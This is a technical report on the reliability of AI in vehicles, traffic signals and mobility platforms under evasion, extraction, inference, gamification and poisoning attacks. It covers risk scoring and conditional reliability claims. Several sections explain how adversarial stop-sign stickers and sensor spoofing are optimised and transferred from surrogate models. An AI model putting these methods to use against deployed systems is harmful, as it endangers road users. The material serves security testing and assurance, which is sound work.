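# Reliability of AI-equipped transport systems under evasion, extraction, inference and gamification attacks

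## How transport systems use AI, and four ways to attack it

An AI-equipped transport system is a vehicle, service or piece of infrastructure with at least one function that depends on a trained model, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Such systems include a car that recognises stop signs with a neural network, a junction whose signals follow a camera's estimate of the traffic, and an app that learns which passenger to match with which vehicle. They can all fail by accident, but people can also exploit the way trained models work to make them fail or to extract secrets from them. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

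The public already depends on these systems. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had driverless taxis in 14 cities by September 2026. They completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

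### Where the models sit

In a vehicle, trained models mostly turn sensor readings into a description of the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the steps in order. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Software filters, synchronises and calibrates the readings, and in many designs fuses them into one picture. Models then detect, classify, locate and track objects, and predict what they will do. The results go to the software that plans and controls the vehicle's motion.

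When the car approaches a stop sign, the camera delivers an array of pixels, and a detector labels one region "stop sign" with a confidence score. Other components work out how far away the sign is. The planner picks a trajectory that ends at the line, and the controller converts that trajectory into braking. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, point out that each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, with little human oversight in between, so a wrong label at the start can affect the braking. A second sensor or a later frame may correct the error first.

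Actual designs are less linear than this. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes two components side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions, while a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, uses camera data to interpret complicated scenes. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Lidar and radar data can therefore contradict a doctored camera image in the sensor fusion encoder, but may help less in the vision-language model.

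Roadside systems use similar sensors to control traffic signals. Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, describe signal control that relies on vehicle trajectories from cameras. When a queue forms at a red light, the camera records it, a model detects and follows the vehicles, and software estimates queue length and traffic volume. A control algorithm then divides the green time between the approaches. An error in the estimate produces a poor timing plan and more delay. Junctions can also exchange radio messages with vehicles, called vehicle-to-everything communication or V2X, in which case the input is whatever the sender reports. Wang and colleagues stress that the data sources depend on one another, so false data can spread from vehicles to a junction or from a compromised junction to vehicles.

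The third place is the service platform. Mobility-as-a-service (MaaS) gives travellers a single interface for planning, booking and paying for journeys across several operators. Its central component is a planner, which suggests journeys, arranges schedules and sets the prices of bundles, as *A Survey of AI-Related Cyber Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains. For part of this work, the planner uses long-established mathematics. It represents the network as a graph, gives each link a weight in time or money, and searches for the path with the lowest total weight.

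Today's decision affects tomorrow's demand, because a traveller who has a bad journey may not come back. Chu and colleagues therefore favour deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from experience which actions give the best long-term results. The network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s. The state consists of the traveller's profile, their satisfaction so far and the current congestion. The reward might be satisfaction, or profit from customers who stay. For each request, the platform chooses the action with the highest value, so one person gets the last nearby car and another waits for a bus. *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems* (2025) covers work that applies the same technique to fleet management, taxi dispatch and ride matching.

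A traveller who fills in a profile or rates a journey has a stake in what the journey planner does next, unlike a camera that supplies data to a car. This opens the platform to a kind of attack that needs no technical skill.

### The four attacks

Chu and colleagues reviewed attacks on the algorithms in MaaS under the headings of evasion, membership inference and model extraction, and gamification. They name all of these as future challenges to "the reliability of AI-equipped systems". The grouping also suits transport well beyond MaaS, though the definitions need to be slightly more precise.

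An evasion attack uses an input or physical object designed to make a model already in use produce a wrong output, without changing the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, and a classifier labelled it 80 km/h. Researchers have also evaded text models and malware detectors. Chu and colleagues therefore define evasion too narrowly when they describe it as an attack on particular types of network layer, such as the convolution layers common in image recognition. Their survey also discusses evasion of large language models.

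An extraction attack recovers a model's parameters, or builds a copy that behaves like the model, without permission. A rival firm might send a journey planner thousands of requests, record the routes and prices it returns, and train its own model on these pairs of requests and responses. Travellers would not notice, but the owner would lose a commercial advantage. An attacker can also use the copy as a surrogate model, preparing evasion attacks on it in private before trying them on the original.

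An inference attack uses a model or published data to learn facts about the people or records behind it. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean the ordinary running of a model.) Suppose a city trained its demand-prediction model on the trips of named commuters. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on than on new ones, so an attacker who tests one commuter's trips and finds a very small error has evidence that those trips were in the training data. This attack is called membership inference. Chu and colleagues place it under their algorithm heading and treat inference from location data separately, as a data-privacy risk. The definition used here is broader and covers both, which makes sense for transport because a list of destinations can reveal a place of worship, a party office or a child's school without any model.

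A gamification attack feeds a decision system false reports or staged behaviour so that its rules favour the attacker or harm others. A traveller who falsely reports deep dissatisfaction may get the last convenient car ahead of an honest traveller making the same trip, because the planner prioritises keeping customers who seem about to leave. Chu and Guo (2023) studied this kind of attack in *Passenger spoofing attack for artificial Intelligence-based Mobility-as-a-Service*. Navigation apps have a similar weakness. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2023) cites an experiment in which Simon Weckert misled them with false information.

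The term "gamification attack" is the survey's own and can confuse readers. It fits because the planner and traveller are playing a game in the economist's sense, each with different goals. In transport research, though, gamification usually means adding game elements to a service to engage its users, as in *Gamification and engagement of tourists and residents in public transportation* (2020). "Gaming" and "strategic manipulation" are also useful search terms for work on the attack.

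The difficulty of each attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the standard terms. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks are rarer in practice, but testers use them to assess the worst case.

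Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Chu and colleagues report that in Behzadan and Munir's black-box experiment on reinforcement-learning models, inputs prepared against one model succeeded against another 70% of the time.

### The NIST grouping, and poisoning

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, the current edition, divides the field differently. It first separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then sorts attacks on predictive AI by the property the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), and groups the main ones into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

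Evasion means nearly the same thing in both schemes. The NIST scheme puts both extraction and inference under privacy, because Vassilev and colleagues use that word for leaks about the model as well as leaks about people. An assurer has reason to separate the two, since extraction harms the company and inference harms the traveller.

NIST has no separate class for gamification. A false report could count as evasion when it affects a single decision and as poisoning when it enters the training data, but it fits evasion poorly. An evasion attack typically takes an input the model handles correctly and alters it slightly until the output is wrong. A false satisfaction rating need not resemble the true one, and the planner's decision may be right for the traveller the rating describes. The weakness is that the system accepts claims nobody checks. A test plan based only on the NIST classes could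 therefore pass a dispatcher that users can easily manipulate.

The four attacks also leave out some that NIST lists. These include energy-latency attacks, which aim to make a model run slowly or use more energy, and, for generative AI, prompt injection, in which instructions planted in the input redirect a language model. Prompt injection matters more as more vehicles and travel apps use language models. Anyone who cites NIST's identifiers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion or NISTAML.031 for model extraction, should know that since June 2025 the publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on the page containing the predictive-AI index.

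The most important attack missing from these four is poisoning, which the Chu survey mentions in its introduction but doesn't give a heading. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something wrong. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the parameters directly. Poisoning happens earlier than evasion and can affect more vehicles. A doctored road sign affects the vehicles that pass it and can be taken down by a road crew, while doctored signs in a training set can affect every vehicle that receives the resulting model. Fixing that model requires finding the bad data and retraining.

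The use of "poisoning" also varies. Wang and colleagues apply it, "with a little abuse of the terminology", to attacks on live decisions as well as on training, so their survey covers much that others would call evasion.

Gamification and poisoning overlap wherever a platform keeps learning from its users. A false rating can get a user a better journey and also distort the next version of the planner. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept learning after release: a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. A dispatch system that retrains on passengers' reports is exposed in the same way.

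### What the attacks damage

Security engineers usually sort harm into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Gupta and Passerone assess attacks on vehicle vision that way. Those three leave out whether anybody gets hurt. Dependability, an older concept from fault-tolerant computing, includes it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Their 2004 paper lists five attributes and adds confidentiality under security. An earlier report, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, counts all six together:

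- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system's state.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

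Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the service deviates from what it should be. An external fault can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability. In the speed-limit sign example, the reflected light is the external fault, the classifier's sensitivity to glare is the vulnerability, and the stored value "80" is the error. A failure occurs if the car speeds up, but not if map data overrides the sign reading and the error stays inside the system.

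Applied to the four attacks, the definitions give this picture:

| Attack | Damages first | Damages indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity: a false object or label enters the system's state | Reliability and safety; availability, if the vehicle stops and stays stopped |
| Extraction | Confidentiality of the model | Integrity, reliability and safety, if the copy helps someone prepare an evasion attack |
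| Inference | Confidentiality of travellers' records | Availability, if the operator has to withdraw the model; integrity, if the findings help an evasion attack |
| Gamification | Integrity: false reports enter the planner's state | Reliability and availability for honest travellers; safety, where the decisions control traffic; maintainability, if false reports contaminate retraining data |

Evasion counts as a breach of integrity because, in this vocabulary, a system's state includes the information it holds, and a stop sign missing from that information is an improper alteration. This stretches the word slightly, since the attacker doesn't alter any files or break into anything. The damage spreads because integrity, according to Avižienis and colleagues, is a prerequisite for availability, reliability and safety. It is perhaps not a prerequisite for confidentiality, since an eavesdropper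 can learn secrets without changing anything.

Extraction and inference therefore do not affect reliability in the strict sense unless they lead to another attack. Chu and colleagues say that all four attacks threaten reliability, but they use the word loosely, to mean something closer to dependability as a whole.

Avižienis and colleagues' second definition of dependability is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. To judge a particular system by this definition, its specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for named classes of fault in a given environment. If an operator's list of faults includes worn sensors and software bugs but not attackers, its dependability claim may be sound for accidents but does not cover attacks.

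## Stating the reliability claim and the attackers it must withstand

A testable reliability claim specifies six things: the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the exposure (how often the system performs the function), the tolerated failure rate, and the attacker. The statement "the system is reliable" specifies none of these, so no test result could contradict it.

Take an invented city platform. It runs 50 driverless shuttles, all with the same software, on mapped routes at up to 40 km/h. Travellers book through a journey planner, which learns from their ratings and complaints whom to offer a shuttle seat and whom to send by bus. The city also publishes demand forecasts for its hospital service, from a model that it trained on the trips of registered patients. A first claim about the shuttles and stop signs might have these parts:

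- Function: register a stop sign in time to brake for it.
- Operating conditions: the mapped routes, day and night, in any weather except fog and heavy snow.
- Failure: the shuttle reaches the point where it must start braking and the software has not registered the sign.
- Exposure: 10 million sign encounters a year across the fleet.
- Tolerated rate: one miss in 100,000 encounters.
- Attacker: none.

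The definition of failure needs the most care. If the city counts only collisions, it will wait years for enough data, and if it counts every video frame with a wrong label, it will record thousands of failures that a later frame corrected. The unit of exposure matters too. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which engineers judge by failures per demand because the number of emergencies in a year does not depend on the protection system. Misses per encounter follow the same logic, because a shuttle on a route with few signs will miss fewer of them even if it reads signs no better.

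### What failure-free driving can show

Suppose the shuttles complete n encounters without a miss. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The city needs 300,000 encounters without a miss to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the fleet completes that many in 11 days. If the run includes one miss, the 3 rises to about 4.7 and the city needs about 474,000 encounters.

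The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble future service. Neither condition holds when there are attackers. Even without them, the trials are not fully independent, because the shuttles pass the same 140 or so signs about 200 times a day each.

At the tolerated rate of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, 10 million encounters a year produce 100 misses. Suppose someone alters one sign so that the software misses it half the time, and the shuttles pass it 2,000 times over ten days before a road crew replaces it. That sign accounts for 0.02% of the year's encounters but causes 1,000 misses, about ten times as many as all the other signs together. The fleet's miss rate rises to about 11 in 100,000, even though the original estimate was accurate for unaltered signs.

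The estimate fails because the attacker chooses the trials. Reliability engineers work with an operational profile, which gives a probability for each kind of input the system will meet. Littlewood and colleagues point out that security never has a fixed profile, because attackers drop methods that fail, learn from their attempts, and invent inputs that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start. The 300,000 clean encounters included no altered signs, so they are no evidence about altered signs. Adding altered signs to the test helps only partly. If a tester makes 300 and the software registers every one, then by the rule of three that tester's signs fool the software less than 1% of the time, but a better-equipped attacker's signs could fool it far more often.

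The damage is large because every shuttle has the same weakness. A sign that fools one shuttle will tend to fool all 50, whereas if one human driver overlooks a dirty sign, the next will probably notice it. After the first few passes, further passes reveal almost nothing new about the sign but add greatly to the harm. Littlewood and colleagues expected breaches to cluster in this way, because some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little effort after the first. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. In eight of them, the attacker obtained a secret or software common to a whole class of vehicles, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. They chose the ten deliberately, so the share is not an estimate for attacks in general.

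### Threat analysis and risk assessment

In the car industry, the attacker part of the claim usually comes from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), as set out in ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition of type approval. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) go through the standard's own example, a headlamp system, in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

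The analyst first defines the item, which is the set of components that carries out a function of the vehicle. The analyst then identifies the assets, meaning anything of value, and the security property each one needs. For example, the signal that requests the lamps needs integrity. Next, the analyst describes a damage scenario, which is a bad outcome for road users, such as the lamps going out at night and the car hitting a tree. Damage can concern safety, finance, operation or privacy. Its impact is rated negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the crash in this example is severe.

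A threat scenario names the cause, in this case a forged "off" request. An attack path lists the steps that lead to it. The attacker gets into the navigation unit over Bluetooth, the unit sends false signals, and a gateway passes them on to the lamps' power switch. The analyst rates the feasibility of that path, here medium, and reads the risk value off a matrix. The standard gives this one as an example:

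| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged request scores 4. In the last step, treatment, the company avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it (with an insurer, for instance) or retains it. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it may then have to monitor.

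Feasibility is the hard part, and the standard leaves the method open. Its annex offers three examples. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
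| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Another method rates attacks only by where the attacker must be. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The third method uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws. The formula multiplies 8.22 by weights for the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and the involvement of a user. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 on this formula, and scores up to 1.05 count as "very low". Both methods therefore give every physical attack the bottom rating,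 whatever the design of the component. An analyst who classed an altered road sign as a physical attack would give it a risk value of 2 even if it caused a fatal crash, although the attacker never has to touch a shuttle.

### Four attack paths on the city platform

The table below applies the attack-potential method to the city platform, with one path for each of the four attacks. The platform and the ratings are both invented. The points follow the order of the factors above.

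| Attack | Path and damage | Impact | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Somebody puts a published sticker pattern on a stop sign; a shuttle enters the junction and hits a cyclist | Severe (safety) | 1+3+0+1+0 = 5, high | 5 | Reduce: compare camera results with the map |
| Extraction | A rival sends the journey planner thousands of requests and trains a copy on the answers; the operator loses business | Moderate (financial) | 4+3+0+0+0 = 7, high | 3 | Reduce: limit requests; retain what remains |
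| Inference | An attacker checks whether a named person's trips were in the hospital model's training data; a match reveals a patient | Major (privacy) | 4+6+3+1+0 = 14, medium | 3 | Avoid: withdraw the model and train a new one without patients' records |
| Gamification | Residents of one street file false complaints and get the shuttle seats; other travellers wait for buses | Moderate (operational) | 0+0+0+0+0 = 0, high | 3 | Reduce: check complaints against trip records |

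The standard fits only the first path well. Its items are parts of vehicles and its damage scenarios concern road users, so an analyst can apply its method to a journey planner but would be working outside its scope. Extraction harms the operator rather than road users, but Breier and Hou note that the standard allows an organisation to add impact categories for its own assets.

The zero for gamification is accurate. Simon Weckert's experiment on navigation apps needed only a wagon and 99 smartphones, according to Yang and Zhu's *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber Resilience Against Deceptive Information Attacks* (2024). Google Maps registered the phones as a traffic jam on a Berlin street and routed drivers elsewhere.

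The evasion rating depends on which attacker the analyst assumes. The 5 points are for a follower who copies a published sticker pattern that happens to work on the shuttles. The first attacker, who has to develop the pattern, might need six months and an expert's skill, which gives 17+6+0+1+0 = 24 points, low feasibility and a risk value of 3. Publishing the pattern would immediately raise the risk value to 5 without any change to the shuttles. Breier and Hou found the same instability in hardware attacks, where one path could receive any of the four ratings depending on the attacker's profile and whether the attack was already known. Smart card evaluators address this by scoring the effort to find an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, and the follower is the sensible default for a fleet in service for ten years or more.

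Analysts also disagree with each other. Breier and Hou cite a supplier-side critique by Greiner and colleagues, who report that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Marques and colleagues scored the forged headlamp request using their own method, based on a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got 3 where the standard's example gives 4. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) consider an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a neural network see an empty road. They rate its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close. That reason is fair for a sticker on someone's car, but weaker for one on a street sign, which anyone can approach.

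A single risk value also hides differences that affect how a risk should be treated. Extraction, inference and gamification all have a risk value of 3 on the city platform, yet one requires an expert and another can be carried out by a disgruntled person with only a phone. Schröder and Breier (2024) concluded in *RMF*, a framework for measuring the risk to machine-learning models in vehicles, that no single value can represent the attacker's effort, and they report four values to be interpreted separately. An assurer who receives a TARA should therefore ask for the factor scores as well as the risk values.

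Breier and Hou's main proposal is that analysts should give a component no credit for resisting attack until there is evidence that it does. A rating of "very low" implies strong resistance, even if nobody has checked. They wrote the rule for hardware and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation. The reasoning still applies, because architecture diagrams don't show how long it takes to design a sticker that fools a given detector, and somebody has to try it to find out.

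### Whether anyone can estimate the probability of attack

Feasibility measures how hard an attack is, but a city council or an insurer may also want to know how likely one is. The classic risk formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Specialists in terrorism risk have argued for years about how to handle the probability of an attack. Ezell and colleagues defend conventional methods, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is an attack or an earthquake.

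Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read risk assessments and respond to them. An attacker can make the defender's ranking wrong by avoiding the attack ranked as most likely. An attacker with no better information may instead choose the attack that the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking correct even if the defender ranked the attacks at random.

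Secrecy does not make the estimate reliable, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, and both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. Success means a million deaths at an undefended target. The defender can prevent 900,000 of those deaths by protecting one target, or 800,000 at whichever target is hit by splitting the protection. A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender protects only B's target. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and that the attacker will switch to A. Protecting only B's target then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. An attacker who tests stickers at home on a surrogate model before choosing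 a sign is doing the same kind of research.

Brown and Cox add that asking intelligence analysts to allow for the attacker's knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They instead recommend robust decisions, which means listing all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across them is smallest. Yang and Zhu favour game theory, which treats attacker and defender as players who respond to each other. The analyst then derives the attacker's choice from the model, but still has to assume what the attacker wants.

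Littlewood and colleagues proposed adapting reliability theory to security by replacing time with effort, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. If E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, then R(e) = P(E > e) is the probability that the system withstands effort e. Effort covers money, time and skill, including time spent studying a different copy of the system. R(e) is a property of the system, but the chance of a breach within a year also depends on how much effort attackers spend in that year.

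They left open what the curve R(e) looks like. Attackers try their best ideas first, which should make success less likely over time, but they also learn, which should make it more likely. If the two effects cancel out, the chance of a breach per unit of effort stays constant and E has an exponential distribution, like the lifetime of a component that never wears out. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) tested such ideas with data from experimental attacks on a computer system by students at Chalmers University in Sweden. It divides the attacks into learning, standard and innovative phases. The data pointed to an exponential distribution in the standard phase.

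An assurer could use little of the work that followed. Vilhelm Verendel's survey of work from 1981 to 2008, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid, because hardly anyone had compared them with operational data. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that the survey's target was too broad, since nobody can represent "health" correctly as a number either, but doctors measure many aspects of it usefully.

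On the city platform, whether a rate of attack can be estimated depends on the attack. Thousands of travellers can file false complaints with little effort, and the operator can audit a sample and count the false ones. Littlewood and colleagues thought that many small attackers, one after another, might look like a steady random process to the system's owner, and they advised starting with systems of modest security, where breaches are frequent enough to study. It is therefore reasonable to estimate a rate of gaming, at least until the planner's rules change and travellers adapt. Past counts would not predict a burst of altered stop signs, because the city might see none for five years and then thirty in a week after somebody posts a pattern online.

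### Claims conditional on a stated attacker

The solution is to claim only how the system behaves when a particular attacker tries to defeat it. Littlewood and colleagues argued for this approach because the pattern of attackers' effort over time is hard to discover, and because that pattern is a property of the environment, while the ability to withstand a given effort is a property of the system.

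The value of a conditional reliability claim depends on how well it describes the attacker. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an evaluation of driving software in simulation, provides a usable model for such a description. Its attacker wants the vehicle to stop or leave its lane, and knows all the parameters of the model that processes camera images. The attacker has no access to the other sensors, the controller or the driving rules, and cannot change any part of the software, but controls a public place to which the vehicle will drive. Because no human is driving, the attacker does not need to disguise the adversarial patch. Testers can use each of these details to design their tests. For example, they can use garish patches but must not alter the lidar data.

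For the shuttles, the city could keep its original claim for unaltered signs and add a second one:

*On the mapped routes, a shuttle misses an altered stop sign on no more than 5% of passes, and a crew restores the sign within one day. The attacker may cover up to a quarter of the sign with printed stickers, has up to a month and an expert's skill, and can study public detectors but not the shuttles' own model.*

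Both halves are testable. If the shuttles pass the sign 200 times in that day, each altered sign causes at most 10 misses on average, compared with 1,000 in the earlier calculation. Suppose the city will accept another 100 misses a year. Its claim then covers up to ten altered signs a year. The city doesn't have to predict how many signs people will alter, and its road crews can count the altered signs they find to see whether that limit has been reached.

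By the rule of three, testers need 60 trials without a miss to support the 5% figure, since 3/60 is 5%. The trials must use 60 separately designed signs, because 60 passes of one sign would mostly repeat a single result. Even then, the bound describes the average sign, while an attacker who makes 60 will put up the most effective one. The testers should therefore report the result for the most effective sign they found alongside the average.

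The car industry is moving towards claims of this type. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that an attack path should have once the protections are in place. The document was still under publication when Breier and Hou wrote in October 2026. A target of "low or below" is a coarse conditional claim. It has the same weaknesses as the feasibility ratings, but the manufacturer must state in advance how much resistance it is aiming for.

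The obvious way to abuse a reliability claim is to assume a weak attacker. The city's second claim assumes that the attacker cannot study the shuttles' own model. This assumption is convenient for the city and may be wrong, since a damaged shuttle sold for parts could contain a copy. Breier and Hou would treat knowledge of the target as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information that cannot be recovered from a spare unit. By that standard, the city must either prove that the model is protected inside the vehicle or test against an attacker who has it. A claim can also go out of date while the system stays the same. If someone publishes a pattern that reduces an attack from a month of expert work to an afternoon of printing, the attacker described in the claim can do more in the same month, and the city must repeat its tests before relying on the 5% again.

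## Testing perception models for evasion

To test its second claim, the city needs 60 altered stop signs as effective as an expert could make them. The testers need to use a computer to search for the pattern that does the most damage, as an attacker would, because sticking tape on signs at random will not make them that effective.

### How a search produces an evasion input

Developers train a detector by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An evasion search leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. In words, it looks for the change, within a set limit, that makes the model most wrong. In symbols:

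maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ the change, f the model, y the correct answer and L the loss. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, may not exceed ε. For stickers, the change can instead be as strong as a printer allows, but it must be zero outside the stickered area. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer maximises the probability of that answer instead. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) state their objective this way in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*.

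Changes found by a search do far more damage than random changes of the same size because many small effects add up. For example, a model's score might be a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its own weight, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way. A detector can therefore cope well with dirt, rain and random noise and still be easy to fool with deliberately chosen changes.

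A tester who has the model's parameters can calculate the best direction of change for every pixel at once. Otherwise, the tester can estimate these directions by sending the model many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, or search for effective changes on a surrogate model.

### Making a pattern work on the road

A pattern optimised for one photograph often fails in the next, because the sign grows, tilts and changes colour as the car approaches. Expectation over transformation deals with this by including the variation in the search:

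maximise E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] over δ, with t drawn at random from T

T is a collection of distances, angles and lighting conditions, t is one of them, and E is the average over many draws of t. Suppose pattern A fools a detector in 99% of frames at 10 metres but only 5% at 5, 15 and 20 metres, while pattern B fools it in 70% at all four distances. B averages 70% and A 28.5%, so a search over all four distances would select B, while one using only the 10-metre view would select A.

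Early work on stop signs, from around 2018, showed that printed patterns could still fool perception models under real viewing conditions. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, credit Eykholt and colleagues with fooling sign recognition using simple stickers. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, in which Chen and colleagues used expectation over transformation to alter stop signs so that a detector, Faster R-CNN, consistently mistook them for other objects. Detectors are generally harder to fool than classifiers because they search the whole scene and examine many overlapping regions, while a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign. Because both attacks are old, any current test should include a stronger one.

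### Transfer from a surrogate

Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task on similar images rely on similar visual features. A search can also exploit quirks unique to the surrogate, and then the attack doesn't transfer.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, measured attack success on eight detectors. SIB, an older attack that alters individual pixels, succeeded in 98.6% of trials on its surrogate, the model used to develop the attack, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on the other seven. Their own attack, DiffSign, succeeded in 82.2% of trials on its surrogate and 42% to 100% on the others. They report an average of 17% for SIB, but that includes the surrogate. The average without it is 5.4%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who has never seen the target.

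*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that conventional pixel-by-pixel attacks on depth estimation transferred poorly between models. A failed transfer test is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, unless the testers have tried several surrogate models and more than one kind of attack.

### Choosing the test

The tester first chooses the attacker's goal. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system detect an object that isn't there. The goal determines which distances matter. A shuttle travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If stickers hide a stop sign until the shuttle is 15 metres away, the attack has worked, even if the detector reads the sign correctly from then on. A false stop sign can also cause harm at close range, by making the shuttle stop suddenly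 in front of other traffic.

The city's claim assumes an attacker without the shuttles' model, so the testers design patterns on public detectors and try them on the shuttles. They should also run a white-box search on the shuttles' model, which they already have. The gap between the two results shows how much the claim depends on keeping the model secret.

The third choice is the medium, and stickers are only one option. Gupta and Passerone describe posters on the road surface that made camera-based detectors report objects that weren't there, LED light that put stripes into a camera's image without people noticing, and 3D-printed shapes that lidar models misclassified as vehicles. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors against lidar, whereas most earlier work had injected false laser pulses or tampered with the electronics. Attackers can also interfere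 with the sensor itself. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a two-lens camera produced a false surface about 2 metres ahead, when the real one was 21 metres away.

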